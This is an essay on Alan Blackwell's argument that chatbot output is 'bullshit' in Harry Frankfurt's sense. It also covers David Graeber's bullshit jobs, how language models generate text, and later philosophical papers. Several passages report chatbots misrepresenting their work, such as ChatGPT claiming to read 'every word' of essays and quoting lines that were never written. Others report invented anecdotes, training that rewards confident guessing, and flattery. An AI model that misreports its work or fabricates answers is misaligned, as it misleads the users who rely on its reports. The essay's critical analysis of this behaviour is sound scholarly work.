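# Alan Blackwell's argument that large language models generate "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense

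## What Frankfurt meant by bullshit, and how a chatbot produces a sentence

Alan Blackwell is Professor of Interdisciplinary Design in the Department of Computer Science and Technology at the University of Cambridge. In *Oops! We Automated Bullshit*, a blog post of 9 November 2023, he wrote that the output of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is "literally bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined the word. Frankfurt's definition is much narrower than everyday usage, and whether it fits a chatbot depends partly on how the chatbot produces sentences. Blackwell also draws on the anthropologist David Graeber, who applied the word to a kind of paid work.

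### Frankfurt's definition

In *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a short book in 2005, Frankfurt complained that everyone can recognise bullshit but nobody has a theory of it. He started from a related idea, the philosopher Max Black's account of "humbug", and gave the example of a Fourth of July orator talking grandly about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the crowd to think he is a patriot and isn't trying to give anyone false beliefs about American history. Frankfurt thought Black's account fit this case fairly well but missed the central feature of bullshit, so he turned to an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein to find it.

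Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, told him after having her tonsils out that she felt like a run-over dog. He replied in disgust that she didn't know how a run-over dog feels. Frankfurt concedes that this reaction is absurd if the story is accurate, and that Wittgenstein may have been joking, but he takes it at face value and asks what Wittgenstein could have objected to. Pascal had appeared to describe her own state without trying to get the description right. She wasn't lying, since she did feel bad, and she hadn't made a mistake while trying to be accurate. Frankfurt calls "this indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit.

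A liar has to believe that he knows the truth, because otherwise he could not steer anyone away from it, and his lie has to fit with the true things around it to work. The bullshitter has neither constraint, and can make up the context as well if he needs to. Robison-Greene (2025), in *Frankfurtian Bullshit 2.0*, compares the three to archers. The truth-teller shoots at the target, the liar deliberately misses it, and the bullshitter spins round and shoots in any direction, though some of his arrows will hit the target.

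Bullshit therefore "need not be false". Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still a counterfeit because of how someone made it. Bullshit can also be carefully crafted, and he counts advertising and public relations, where skilled people labour over every word, among the classic cases. For the argument about chatbots, the most important feature of this definition is that it doesn't depend on accuracy. A score on a test of facts can't establish whether a speaker is bullshitting, since bullshit can be true and an honest speaker can be wrong a great deal.

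Frankfurt thought bullshit was "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are" because the liar, like the honest speaker, responds to the truth, even though he defies its authority, while the bullshitter pays it no attention. He adds that someone who keeps asserting whatever suits him may lose the habit of attending to how things are, and that lying does less damage of this sort. He gives no evidence for this beyond the argument itself. Since the claim is about damage to the speaker, anyone applying it to a machine would have to show similar damage elsewhere, presumably in the people who read the output.

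Frankfurt's account of where bullshit comes from is easier to apply to chatbots. He writes that bullshit is unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk without knowing what they are talking about. His examples are politicians and citizens who feel obliged to have an opinion on everything.

Frankfurt calls indifference to truth the essence of bullshit, but later in the essay he says that the bullshitter's only indispensable characteristic is that he misrepresents what he is up to. A speaker can meet the first condition without meeting the second. In what Americans call a bull session, friends try out opinions on sex or religion without being committed to them. They are not much constrained by the truth, yet Frankfurt does not count their talk as bullshit, because nobody present pretends otherwise. This suggests that indifference to truth is not enough to make talk bullshit.

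In 2018 the philosopher Andreas Stokke condensed Frankfurt's view into four conditions:

1. The speaker is indifferent to whether what she says is true or false. *(State of mind.)*
2. The speaker is indifferent to what her audience believes. *(State of mind.)*
3. The speaker intends to deceive her audience into thinking that she is not bullshitting. *(State of mind, and specifically an intention.)*
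4. Bullshitting and lying are incompatible. *(A relation between two acts, though it rests on the different states of mind behind them.)*

Philosophers have produced counterexamples to each of these conditions. Some instead define bullshitting as speaking without adequate evidence, others as indifference to inquiry or too little concern for the audience, and a few doubt that any single definition will work. All four conditions describe a speaker with a mind, which is the obvious difficulty in applying them to software. Academic papers from 2024 onwards discuss this difficulty at length.

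The philosopher G. A. Cohen's rival account avoids the difficulty by defining bullshit as text that nobody can make clear, which is a property of the words, whoever or whatever produced them. Cohen accepted that both his kind and Frankfurt's exist, as Practical Ethics' *the weaponization of bullshit* (2022) points out. But his definition would cover little of what worries people about chatbots, because their false statements are usually clear.

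### Graeber's bullshit jobs

In *Bullshit Jobs*, Graeber (2018) developed his definition in steps, and began with employment so pointless, unnecessary or pernicious that even the employee cannot justify its existence. His model case is Kurt, who works for a subcontractor of a subcontractor of a subcontractor of the German military. When a soldier moves two rooms down the hall, Kurt drives up to 500 kilometres to supervise moving the soldier's computer, and the whole process takes about fifteen pages of paperwork.

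Graeber then tested the definition on a Mafia hit man. The work is certainly pernicious, but he found that "bullshit job" did not fit, because a hit man makes few false claims about what he does. So Graeber added that the employee must also feel obliged to pretend that the job has a point. He said explicitly that this brings his use of the word close to the ordinary one, since bullshitting is a form of dishonesty. Frankfurt had also considered pointless work, since one of the dictionary senses he examined was the British military "bull", meaning spit-and-polish and red tape. He described these as tasks cut off from the purpose that is supposed to justify them.

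The magazine Overland and Welcome to the Jungle's *Bullshit Jobs*, a guide to the book, summarise Graeber's five types along these lines:

- **Flunkies** make someone else look or feel important.
- **Goons** do work with an aggressive element, such as talking people into things that defy their common sense.
- **Duct tapers** deal with a fault that ought not to exist, like the man who empties the bucket under a roof that his employer will not mend.
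- **Box tickers** allow an organisation to claim that it is doing something that it is not doing.
- **Taskmasters** hand out work to people who do not need a supervisor, or invent pointless work for them.

Graeber thought surveys had "overwhelmingly" confirmed his hunch. When YouGov asked Britons in 2015 whether their jobs made a meaningful contribution to the world, 37 percent said no, 50 percent said yes and 13 percent were unsure. But this question is broader than Graeber's definition. A person can think her work adds nothing to the world and still see why her employer wants it done, and YouGov did not ask about pretending.

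### One word at a time

A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Blackwell relies on a description by Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets back "Neil Armstrong". Strictly speaking, she has asked which words are most likely to follow that phrase, given the statistics of English text, though she thinks she has asked about the Moon. If she types an unfinished sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed, she gets "the Shire" by the same operation, although the first answer is a fact about the world and the second is a fact about a novel.

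Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The model returns a probability for every possible next word. The figures here are invented for illustration.

| Next word | Probability (invented) | Resulting statement |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | true |
| Sydney | 0.30 | false |
| Melbourne | 0.07 | false |
| all other words | 0.03 | depends on what follows |

The program draws one word at random in proportion to these numbers, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) describes this loop. In a thousand runs, about 600 answers will name Canberra and about 300 will name Sydney. The same process produces both answers, with no separate malfunction behind the wrong ones. Once "Sydney" is in the text, the program predicts the next words from a sentence that names Sydney as the capital, so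 the details that follow will tend to fit the mistake. Developers can make the program always choose the most likely word. It would then answer Canberra every time, but where a common error has a higher probability than the correct answer, it would give the error every time.

Canberra is the most probable word mostly because people who wrote about Australia named its capital correctly. The truth therefore affects the probabilities indirectly, through writers who cared about it or at least looked it up.

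Shanahan concluded that the bare model "has no notion of truth or falsehood" because it cannot check its words against the world or against other speakers. He has since softened the tone of this argument, though not its substance. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) regrets writing that many tasks demanding intelligence can be "reduced to" next-word prediction. He says that "cast as" would have been better, and that he did not mean to rule out calling such systems intelligent.

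Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of the four from OpenAI, offer a more pointed challenge in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that producing one word at a time is statistically no more significant in a model than in a human speaker, who also does so. They also cite experiments in which a model's internal activity carried signals that predict whether its statements are accurate. If they are right, the fact that a model only predicts the next word does not establish that it is indifferent to truth. But Frankfurt's definition depends on whether the model uses such a signal to determine its output, and the presence of the signal does not show that it does.

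The industry would usually call the Sydney answer a "hallucination", meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact. In May 2025 Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They explain such errors by arguing that generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Under their assumptions, a model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements if used to sort them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so when one appears only once in the training text, nothing else there helps the model get it right. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, we should expect a model that has had only its initial training to get at least a fifth of them wrong, even if every sentence in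 the text was true.

In *The BS-meter* (Trevisan, Giddens et al., 2024), Blackwell and his co-authors object to the word "hallucination". They argue that only something with a mind can hallucinate, and that talk of a machine's mental life is "simply more bullshit". Kalai and his co-authors agree that the phenomenon is quite unlike the human experience. A more important difference between the two words is that "hallucination" refers only to false outputs, whereas "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense depends on how a statement came about. If it applies to the false answer "Sydney", it also applies to the correct answer "Canberra".

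### The pretrained model and the chatbot layer

The loop described so far belongs to the pretrained model, which only continues text. If it is given a question, it might well continue with more questions. Turning it into ChatGPT takes a second set of components, a chatbot layer that Trevisan and colleagues, borrowing from Shanahan, call the dialogue management system. One part of this layer is a hidden prompt. In Shanahan's illustration, the system places a short script before the user's question. The script introduces a conversation between a human and a clever, knowledgeable AI and includes a couple of sample answers, so that the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Other parts are filters and further training on examples of instructions and good responses. Companies publish little about the details.

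The word "layer" is slightly misleading. It fits prompts and filters, which sit around the model, but further training changes the numbers inside the model, so the product no longer contains the original pretrained model.

The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. RLHF therefore rewards answers that people approve of. These are often true, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF and similar methods reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But raters who cannot check an answer have to judge it by how it reads. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025),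 raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) likewise describes reward models as imperfect proxies for truthfulness.

The tests developers use to compare models also favor guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so developers who tune for the score will end up with a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in written exams. Frankfurt thought bullshitting was closer to bluffing than to lying.

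Trevisan and colleagues attribute the bullshit to the chatbot layer. They say the pretrained model encodes many language-games, Wittgenstein's term for uses of language together with the activities that give them sense, such as reporting an event, joking, reasoning and bullshitting. In their view, the chatbot layer makes bullshitting prominent, though they infer this largely from how such products work and don't demonstrate it. Kalai and colleagues trace false statements to pretraining and attribute their persistence to the tests used to evaluate models. The two accounts are partly compatible, since one concerns a manner of speaking and the other a rate of error, but they differ on the remedy. If the chatbot layer is responsible, a company could build a different layer around much the same model. On the statistical account, some errors are already in the pretrained model. If the model never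 properly learned someone's birthday, for example, later training can at most make it answer "I don't know".

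## Blackwell's argument in his blog and in Moral Codes, 2023 to 2026

Writers were calling language models bullshitters well before Blackwell did. The 2020 Nautilus essay "Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit" applied Frankfurt's idea to GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "A Few Words About Bullshit" on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Trevisan and colleagues list four more pieces from 2022. In one, from December, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator" and added in their title that it could still be "amazingly useful".

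McQuillan (2023), in *We come to bury ChatGPT, not to praise it*, used the same phrase that February without mentioning Frankfurt. He meant that the program guesses at plausible words and "has no idea what it's talking about". He also argued, as Blackwell later did in his post, that the model learned its patterns of language from the raw internet, including conspiracy theories, and that institutions invest in such technology because it can replace workers or make their jobs less secure.

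Blackwell added David Graeber's account of bullshit jobs to Frankfurt's account of bullshit as a kind of speech, and argued that ChatGPT had automated both the speech and the jobs. Unlike McQuillan, who worried about what would happen to the workers, Blackwell asked whether anyone needed their work.

### The argument of November 2023

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park at the start of November 2023. Afterwards the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Elon Musk before an invited audience and sought reassurance about jobs. Musk replied that no one would need to work, as the London Review of Books' *Llamas, Pizzas, Mandolins* recounts. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Daft Punk* (2023), published the day after the summit closed, noted that work had not been on the formal agenda. Blackwell published his post a week after the summit and responded in it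 to Musk's prediction, among other things.

The post is short and informal. Put in order of dependence, its argument runs roughly like this:

1. ChatGPT imitates text from the internet, with some randomness, and does not use logic or facts to decide what comes next. Blackwell leans here on the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that it "just makes up stuff that sounds good".
2. Text of this sort can still be very persuasive. Blackwell cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who fears chatbots that persuade without being intelligent, in the manner of Donald Trump or Boris Johnson.
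3. Frankfurt's bullshitter is someone who pays no attention to the truth.
4. ChatGPT's training text came from Twitter, Facebook, Reddit and other "huge archives of bullshit", along with plenty of facts from Wikipedia and professional writers.
5. ChatGPT contains "no algorithm" to check which parts of that text are true.
6. Its output is therefore "literally bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense.
7. Many people have jobs that consist of producing bullshit, such as writing pointless reports.
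8. ChatGPT can easily do that work.
9. The thing to regulate is therefore bullshit, and the thing to discuss is which jobs are worthwhile.

The conclusion in step 6 depends on steps 4 and 5. It doesn't depend on Hinton's point, which explains why anyone should worry, because Frankfurt's definition doesn't require bullshit to persuade anybody. *Oops! We Automated Bullshit* presents steps 4 and 5 in two consecutive sentences as if they were one argument, but they are separate arguments, and one is considerably stronger than the other.

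### Bad training text and the missing check

Blackwell's argument about training text is that a program that imitates bullshit will produce bullshit. His example is Twitter, which encourages politicians who don't care whether what they say is true. Developers can then use the archive of their statements to train "automatic bullshit generators".

This is plausible as a prediction about what a chatbot's prose will be like, but it is weak support for the claim that the prose is "literally bullshit". Blackwell himself says that the training text also contains plenty of facts, so the argument could show at most that some of the output resembles bullshit. Also, whether a statement is bullshit under Frankfurt's definition depends on how someone came to make it. An archivist who faithfully copies out a politician's bullshit is therefore not bullshitting, and someone who copies a careful sentence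 has not necessarily taken the care its author did.

The argument from the missing check would apply even to a model trained only on true sentences. If those sentences included "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the largest city in Australia", the model could still combine the two patterns and produce "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and nothing in the program would stop it. The birthday errors that Kalai and his co-authors studied are a similar case. The model wouldn't have checked its true sentences either, so the charge of bullshit would cover those too. indi.ca's *How ChatGPT Is A Bullshit Artist* quotes Frankfurt's comparison with a counterfeit to make the same point.

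A company could fix the problem by choosing better training text if bad text were the only cause, but if the cause is the missing check, better text would make the chatbot more accurate without changing the kind of thing it produces.

But step 6 doesn't quite follow from step 5, because Frankfurt wrote about a lack of concern for truth and Blackwell has shown a lack of checking. People often lack one without lacking the other. A witness describing a car that sped past her can't check what she saw, but she may care a great deal about getting it right. A careful liar may check his facts to keep his story consistent. An oven thermometer neither checks its readings nor cares about them, yet nobody would call them bullshit, presumably because its maker designed it so that its readings follow the temperature.

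There are two ways to close the gap. One is to treat concern as a state of mind. ChatGPT then lacks concern if it has no mind, but the absence of a checking algorithm is irrelevant, since adding one would not give the program a mind. The other is to treat concern as a matter of design and ask how much the truth of a statement affects whether the product makes it. Blackwell's phrase "no algorithm" suggests that he had something like this in mind. This reading makes step 5 relevant, but truth can influence a product's output to different degrees. It had some influence on ChatGPT even in 2023, because accurate writers shaped the training text and human raters often preferred true answers. The degree can also vary between products. If a company adds a procedure for looking statements up, the premise changes, and someone would then have to examine how well the procedure works.

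The post also leaves out Frankfurt's other requirement, that the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. Blackwell supplied something like it a year later in a paper with Trevisan and others. They compare the chatbot layer to what literary theorists call paratext, meaning the title, cover, blurb and other material that influences how a reader understands a book. The chatbot layer presents a "simple series of probabilistically-chosen words" as one side of a conversation between people. The word "I" in the answers, for example, is a convention that the developers could have left out. Following a suggestion of Shanahan's, they also ask how users would react if every answer opened with a reminder that it came from the statistics of words.

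They are also more cautious than the post, saying outright that they do not think language models can only ever produce bullshit, and that a different chatbot layer could bring out other uses of language. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from the missing check. If a chatbot never used "I" and labelled every answer as a statistical guess, but still checked nothing, its output would be bullshit by the 2023 reasoning but probably not by the 2024 reasoning, because it would no longer be presented as anything other than a guess. The later position is closer to Frankfurt, who did not count a bull session among friends as bullshit.

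### The labour argument

Blackwell's argument about work starts with three examples from Graeber's book: people who write pointless reports, people who relay messages between others, and people who listen to complaints they can do nothing about. In *Oops! We Automated Bullshit*, he argues that ChatGPT could easily do all of this because "we train people for bullshit jobs by training them to generate bullshit", and a machine that has learned to produce the same text can take over. He writes that Musk may therefore be right that nobody will have to work, if bullshit is the only kind of work we need.

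Blackwell's remark about training is an accusation against education, where he works as a professor, as well as against employers. Crooked Timber's *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* (2023) describes a small illustration of this, in which a smart student confessed that it was possible to pass the author's weekly quizzes without doing the reading. This is only one anecdote, and it concerns coursework rather than employment.

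A larger difficulty is that the argument moves between two senses of "bullshit". Graeber uses the word for pointless jobs, while Frankfurt uses it for a way of talking. Kurt, Graeber's model case, has a bullshit job, but his paperwork may be accurate in every detail. Trevisan and colleagues try to connect the two senses with the example of a smooth car salesman, borrowed from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. He bullshits in Frankfurt's sense if he feigns interest in the customer and talks up the cars. His job is bullshit in Graeber's sense if the customer would do better with a plain description of the car. The salesman can fit both definitions, but for different reasons. How often the two senses coincide is an empirical question, which Blackwell and his co-authors later tried to answer with their BS-meter.

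The reverse inference, that a task is pointless if ChatGPT can do it, is worse. Even in 2023, ChatGPT could translate a letter or help a programmer find a fault, and people need both. Blackwell doesn't deny this, but his joke about Musk works only if the jobs that chatbots threaten are mostly useless.

Blackwell says that over 30 percent of British workers believe their own job "contributes nothing of any value to society". He credits Graeber, so he is presumably referring to the YouGov poll in which 37 percent said their job didn't make a meaningful contribution to the world. Blackwell's wording is stronger than the poll supports, because someone could give that answer and still think their job has some value.

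Other surveys give lower numbers. In *Alienation Is Not "Bullshit"*, Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell used large surveys of employees in the European Union to test Graeber's theory. In 2015 only about 5 percent said they rarely or never felt that their work was useful, down from about 8 percent in 2005. This feeling was more common among cleaners and refuse collectors, whose work Graeber thought essential, than among clerical and administrative staff. Soffia, Wood and Burchell blamed it on bad management and alienation, Marx's term for workers' estrangement from what they do.

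Simon Walo replied in 2023 with *"Bullshit" After All?*, which used a survey of 1,811 American workers. About 19 percent rarely or never felt that their work was useful and had a positive effect on society. People in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to feel this way, even after Walo allowed for differences in working conditions. He concluded that Graeber was partly right about which occupations are the problem, and that alienation matters too.

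Some of the gap between 5, 19 and 37 percent must come from differences between the questions. An employee can feel useful to her boss but doubt that she is any use to the world, so asking about "useful work" will tend to turn up fewer discontented people than asking YouGov's question. But I doubt any of the three numbers is the one Blackwell needs.

His argument is about how much paid work consists of producing text nobody needs, which none of these surveys measured. If Soffia and her co-authors are right about cleaners and refuse collectors, many of the people who feel useless do physical work that a chatbot cannot take over.

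The argument holds even if a smaller share of office work is pointless writing, since a chatbot can probably produce whatever there is. But this may not benefit anyone. A company that used to commission one pointless report a month can now have one every day. Leeds University Business School's *ChatGPT* points out that automating a job raises productivity if the job was necessary, but may not otherwise.

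### Moral Codes and Blackwell's recommendations

Blackwell was finishing *Moral Codes* when he wrote the post. In September 2023 Willard McCarty, who edits the Humanist discussion list, circulated an announcement of it with a link to a free preview of the full text. MIT Press published the book in August 2024. Its chapters on chatbots include "Intending and Attending: Chatting to the Stochastic Parrots" and "A Meaningful Conversation with the Internet" (Blackwell, 2024). The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, which Blackwell also cites in his post. It describes a program that strings words together by probability without reference to what they mean.

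According to the announcement, the book's central argument is that all software is representation. A programming language represents a problem so that someone can solve it. AI like ChatGPT represents human beings, in the tradition of Pygmalion and Frankenstein, and Blackwell considers it a work of literature rather than a branch of science. He remarks that the easiest way for a machine to pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation, is to make humans more stupid. The post's claim about training people to generate bullshit is much the same idea applied to office work.

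His alternative is software that people can instruct, understand and change on their own terms. "Moral Code" in the book's title stands for More Open Representations, Accessible to Learning, with Control Over Digital Expression. The publisher's summary, reproduced in New Books Network's *Alan F. Blackwell, "Moral Codes"*, describes the alternative more bluntly as less AI and better programming languages. It also mentions his criticism of software that imposes strict word counts or reduces human contact to likes and emojis. This criticism bears on the blog post because his example of a place that encourages bullshit was Twitter, whose design people chose.

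A spreadsheet shows the appeal of the idea. If a total looks wrong, the user can click on the cell, read the formula and correct it. If a chatbot gives a wrong total, she can ask again, but she can't inspect the sentence to find the step that went wrong. Software that people can inspect lets them find out where a number came from, which is what the argument from the missing check was about. It doesn't guarantee that the number is true, since a spreadsheet will also add up invented sales figures correctly.

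Blackwell's recommendation in the post is "The problem isn't AI. What we need to regulate is the bullshit." He suggests, not very seriously, that the next prime minister should hold a summit on bullshit to work out whose jobs are worthwhile and which ones we could happily lose. When McCarty recommended the blog to the Humanist list in December 2025, Lana (2025), in *on AI*, quoted the line back with the comment "wonderful".

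Blackwell gives no details of what such regulation would involve. A law against indifference to truth would reach advertising and most election campaigns, which were among Frankfurt's examples. It would also have to cover true statements made with the same indifference. Regulating products looks more manageable, though that would still be regulation of AI, even if Blackwell calls it something else. An official can't easily establish whether a politician cares about the truth, but she could ask a company what its chatbot does to check an answer and whether it misleads users about where its answers come from.

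### The posts of 2025 and 2026

The index of Blackwell's blog at the Department of Computer Science and Technology shows his attention moving from the program to its owners. In the summary of his 10 April 2025 post, "AI is a Business Model, not a Technology", he asks how an engineer of the 1990s would have designed a system to maximise inequality. His most recent post, from 18 June 2026, is about consciousness. In its summary, he observes that researchers love discussing the ethics of machine consciousness and that humans have consciousness too. This touches on whether a chatbot has a mind but doesn't specifically address truth or bullshit.

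Blackwell returned to bullshit in "Why did Elon Musk make a racist AI?", a post published by the Department of Computer Science and Technology on 19 May 2025. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, had been bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Blackwell cites George Orwell, who wrote that a writer should "let the meaning choose the word". He argues that chatbots do the reverse because they are trained to predict words. He adds that the men who sell them, like politicians and conspiracy theorists, are driven by the size of their audience, and that they and their machines will say anything "so long as you keep listening".

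This fills a gap in the 2023 argument. Frankfurt's bullshitter has a hidden aim, and it is hard to say what aim a word-predicting program could have. In the 2025 version, the aim belongs to the seller, who wants an audience and money. However, the post doesn't show that companies train chatbots to hold an audience. The training described earlier rewards answers that raters prefer, which could easily encourage flattery but is different from rewarding answers that keep people listening.

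Grok also fits Blackwell's argument poorly. His summary describes it as "programmed to promote" a particular conspiracy theory, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's hidden prompt. Whoever made that change cared what Grok said about South Africa. That is closer to propaganda than to indifference, and if the person knew the claim was false, Frankfurt would have called it lying. Flattery fits Blackwell's account better, since a chatbot that agrees with everyone will tell two users with opposite views that each is right.

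## Academic papers on whether chatbots bullshit, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, published "ChatGPT is bullshit" in the journal Ethics and Information Technology. Most of the later papers respond to it. Its conclusion is close to the one Blackwell had reached seven months earlier, but it does not cite him, and nothing in it suggests that the three had read his post. They also tried to explain how a program could meet Frankfurt's conditions, which Blackwell had not done.

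### Soft and hard bullshit

Frankfurt treated indifference to truth and misrepresenting what one is up to as essential to bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater keep both features by distinguishing two kinds of bullshit. They define bullshit in general as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about her agenda, and soft bullshit if she doesn't.

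"ChatGPT is Bullshit" includes a soft kind of bullshit, which requires no intent to deceive people about the speaker's aims, because some of Frankfurt's own examples involve no such deception. Fania Pascal, who said she felt like a run-over dog, was hardly trying to fool Wittgenstein about how much she knew of how such a dog feels. Marlboro's advertisers suggested that smokers were as brave as cowboys, but they probably weren't pretending to believe it. However, the wider definition also seems to include bull sessions among friends, which Frankfurt expressly left out.

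They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, the best guide to them is its design, and its developers designed it to produce text that reads like a person's. It may produce more true sentences than false ones, because people are right more often than chance, but many human bullshitters also say more true things than false ones.

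The first branch is too broad, as they realise, since a rock doesn't intend to convey truths either. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a claim, and that its design makes bullshit effective in a way that the design of a pen or a dictionary does not. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends mainly on ChatGPT's design and very little on its lack of intention to convey truths. Blackwell's phrase "no algorithm" also concerned the design.

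Hicks and his co-authors make a conditional case for hard bullshit, in two versions. In one, the bullshitter is the user, such as a student who hands in a ChatGPT essay and wants the marker to think that an attentive person wrote it. In the other, it is the program, which its developers refined by something like artificial selection. Some philosophers think selection can give a thing aims. They also appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means attributing beliefs and desires to a system to predict what it will do. Hicks and his co-authors argue that someone who assumes ChatGPT wants to tell the truth will predict it badly, and will do better by assuming that it is trying to pass for a person. They admit that this second version depends on controversial views about the mind.

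They also cite a 2002 remark by Frankfurt that supports one of Blackwell's weaker arguments, the one based on bad training text. Frankfurt wrote that if the person who originated a statement didn't care whether it was true, the statement is still bullshit when somebody else repeats it. A chatbot that reproduces a politician's bullshit word for word therefore outputs bullshit, however the chatbot works. But the remark supports Blackwell's argument only when a chatbot repeats text verbatim, and chatbots mostly recombine what they have learned.

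Hicks and his co-authors object to the word "hallucination" for practical reasons. It implies that ChatGPT normally perceives the world and makes errors only when that perception lapses, so that better input would cure them. But the same process produces both its errors and its correct answers. A policymaker who believes the metaphor might expect a chatbot to become reliable once its developers connect it to a good database. Hicks and his co-authors cite tests from 2023 in which ChatGPT, linked to the calculation program Wolfram Alpha, improved only moderately at simple mathematics and often failed to put its requests in a usable form. Those tests show that the early connections worked badly, but not that a chatbot with a working connection would still be bullshitting.

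### Indifference without a mind

The most serious objection to calling chatbots bullshitters is that indifference is an attitude and a program has no attitudes. A juror can be indifferent to a verdict because she could care about it. Hicks and his co-authors reply that Frankfurt describes the bullshitter mainly by what he lacks, such as when he "pays no attention" to the truth. So, they argue, a program with no attitudes at all can still count as a bullshitter.

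Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts this for the sake of argument but raises a further problem: a bullshitter has to say something. Stones on a beach can happen to form the word "hi" without greeting anybody. Many philosophers of language think that saying something requires intentions. If they are right and ChatGPT has none, it says nothing whose truth it could be indifferent to.

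Her solution, published in October 2024, is a separate definition for machines. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question with a statement it has not assessed for truth. The limit to factual questions excludes requests for fiction, where the user doesn't want reliable information. Chatbots also differ from the wind because their developers built them to produce replies that serve as answers.

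Blackwell argued that chatbots bullshit because they have no checking algorithm. Fisher's definition supplies the premise he needed to make that inference valid. But it also implies that a chatbot can stop bullshitting, which Blackwell's post didn't consider.

In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time former prime minister John Major fell in a pond, although she knew of no such incident. It produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992, in which Major, soaked, smiled good-naturedly in front of photographers. A month later it replied to the same question that there was no record of this. Fisher suggested that ChatGPT might have begun to check itself, but withdrew the suggestion in a footnote because other users had still obtained false stories from similar prompts.

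Her proposed guardrails are more convincing than the anecdote. A developer could have the system check an answer against outside sources before the user sees it, or pass factual questions to a search engine or a calculator. She thinks ChatGPT isn't bullshitting when it successfully uses Wolfram Alpha, while Hicks's team draws the opposite conclusion.

Fisher's standard for avoiding bullshit is very low. A system must take some account of truth, but its answers need not be true and its sources need not be good. She compares such a system to a person who sincerely repeats what he read in a bad newspaper, and who is wrong but isn't bullshitting. The comparison works for people because sincerity is part of what we are judging. Applied to a product, the same standard would let a company escape the charge of bullshit by adding a check so poor that it almost never changed an answer.

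Blackwell could also reply, as his 2025 post on Grok suggests, that the indifference belongs to the people who sell the chatbot, who certainly have minds. This avoids the objection but makes the charge depend on facts about particular companies. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes "bullshit without bullshitter", which arises whenever a process rewards assertions for being convincing and takes no account of accuracy. The training on human ratings described earlier only partly fits this description, since raters often prefer true answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) instead treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense.

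Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, answer part of Fisher's worry. They argue that when a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence is true and has its ordinary meaning, because the conventions of English give it that meaning whether or not the chatbot has a mind or intentions. They leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything by the sentence, so their argument doesn't establish that the chatbot is a speaker.

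One of Stone and Stojnić's examples also bears on Frankfurt's requirement of misrepresentation. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it assured her that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she hadn't written. Stone and Stojnić point out that we can fault such answers only if the words mean what they normally mean. The assurance also misrepresented what the program was doing, whether or not ChatGPT intended to deceive her, though for Frankfurt the bullshitter does this on purpose.

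Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *Bullshit universities*, take the opposite view of meaning and apply it to teaching. They argue that a machine cannot tell anyone anything, because telling is an act for which the teller is responsible. They also call AI output "meaningless bullshit", relying on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom a word's meaning depends partly on what using it commits the speaker to do. A child who announces that the house is on fire and then settles down with her teddy bear doesn't understand what she is saying. In their view, machines cannot act at all, so the sentences machines produce have no content. They conclude that universities should not replace teachers with AI. Their account of motives is muddled, since they say both that these systems care about nothing and that they want to provoke a reaction. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* accuses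 them of confusing human intent with a statistical system, though it overcorrects by calling such systems "accuracy-driven".

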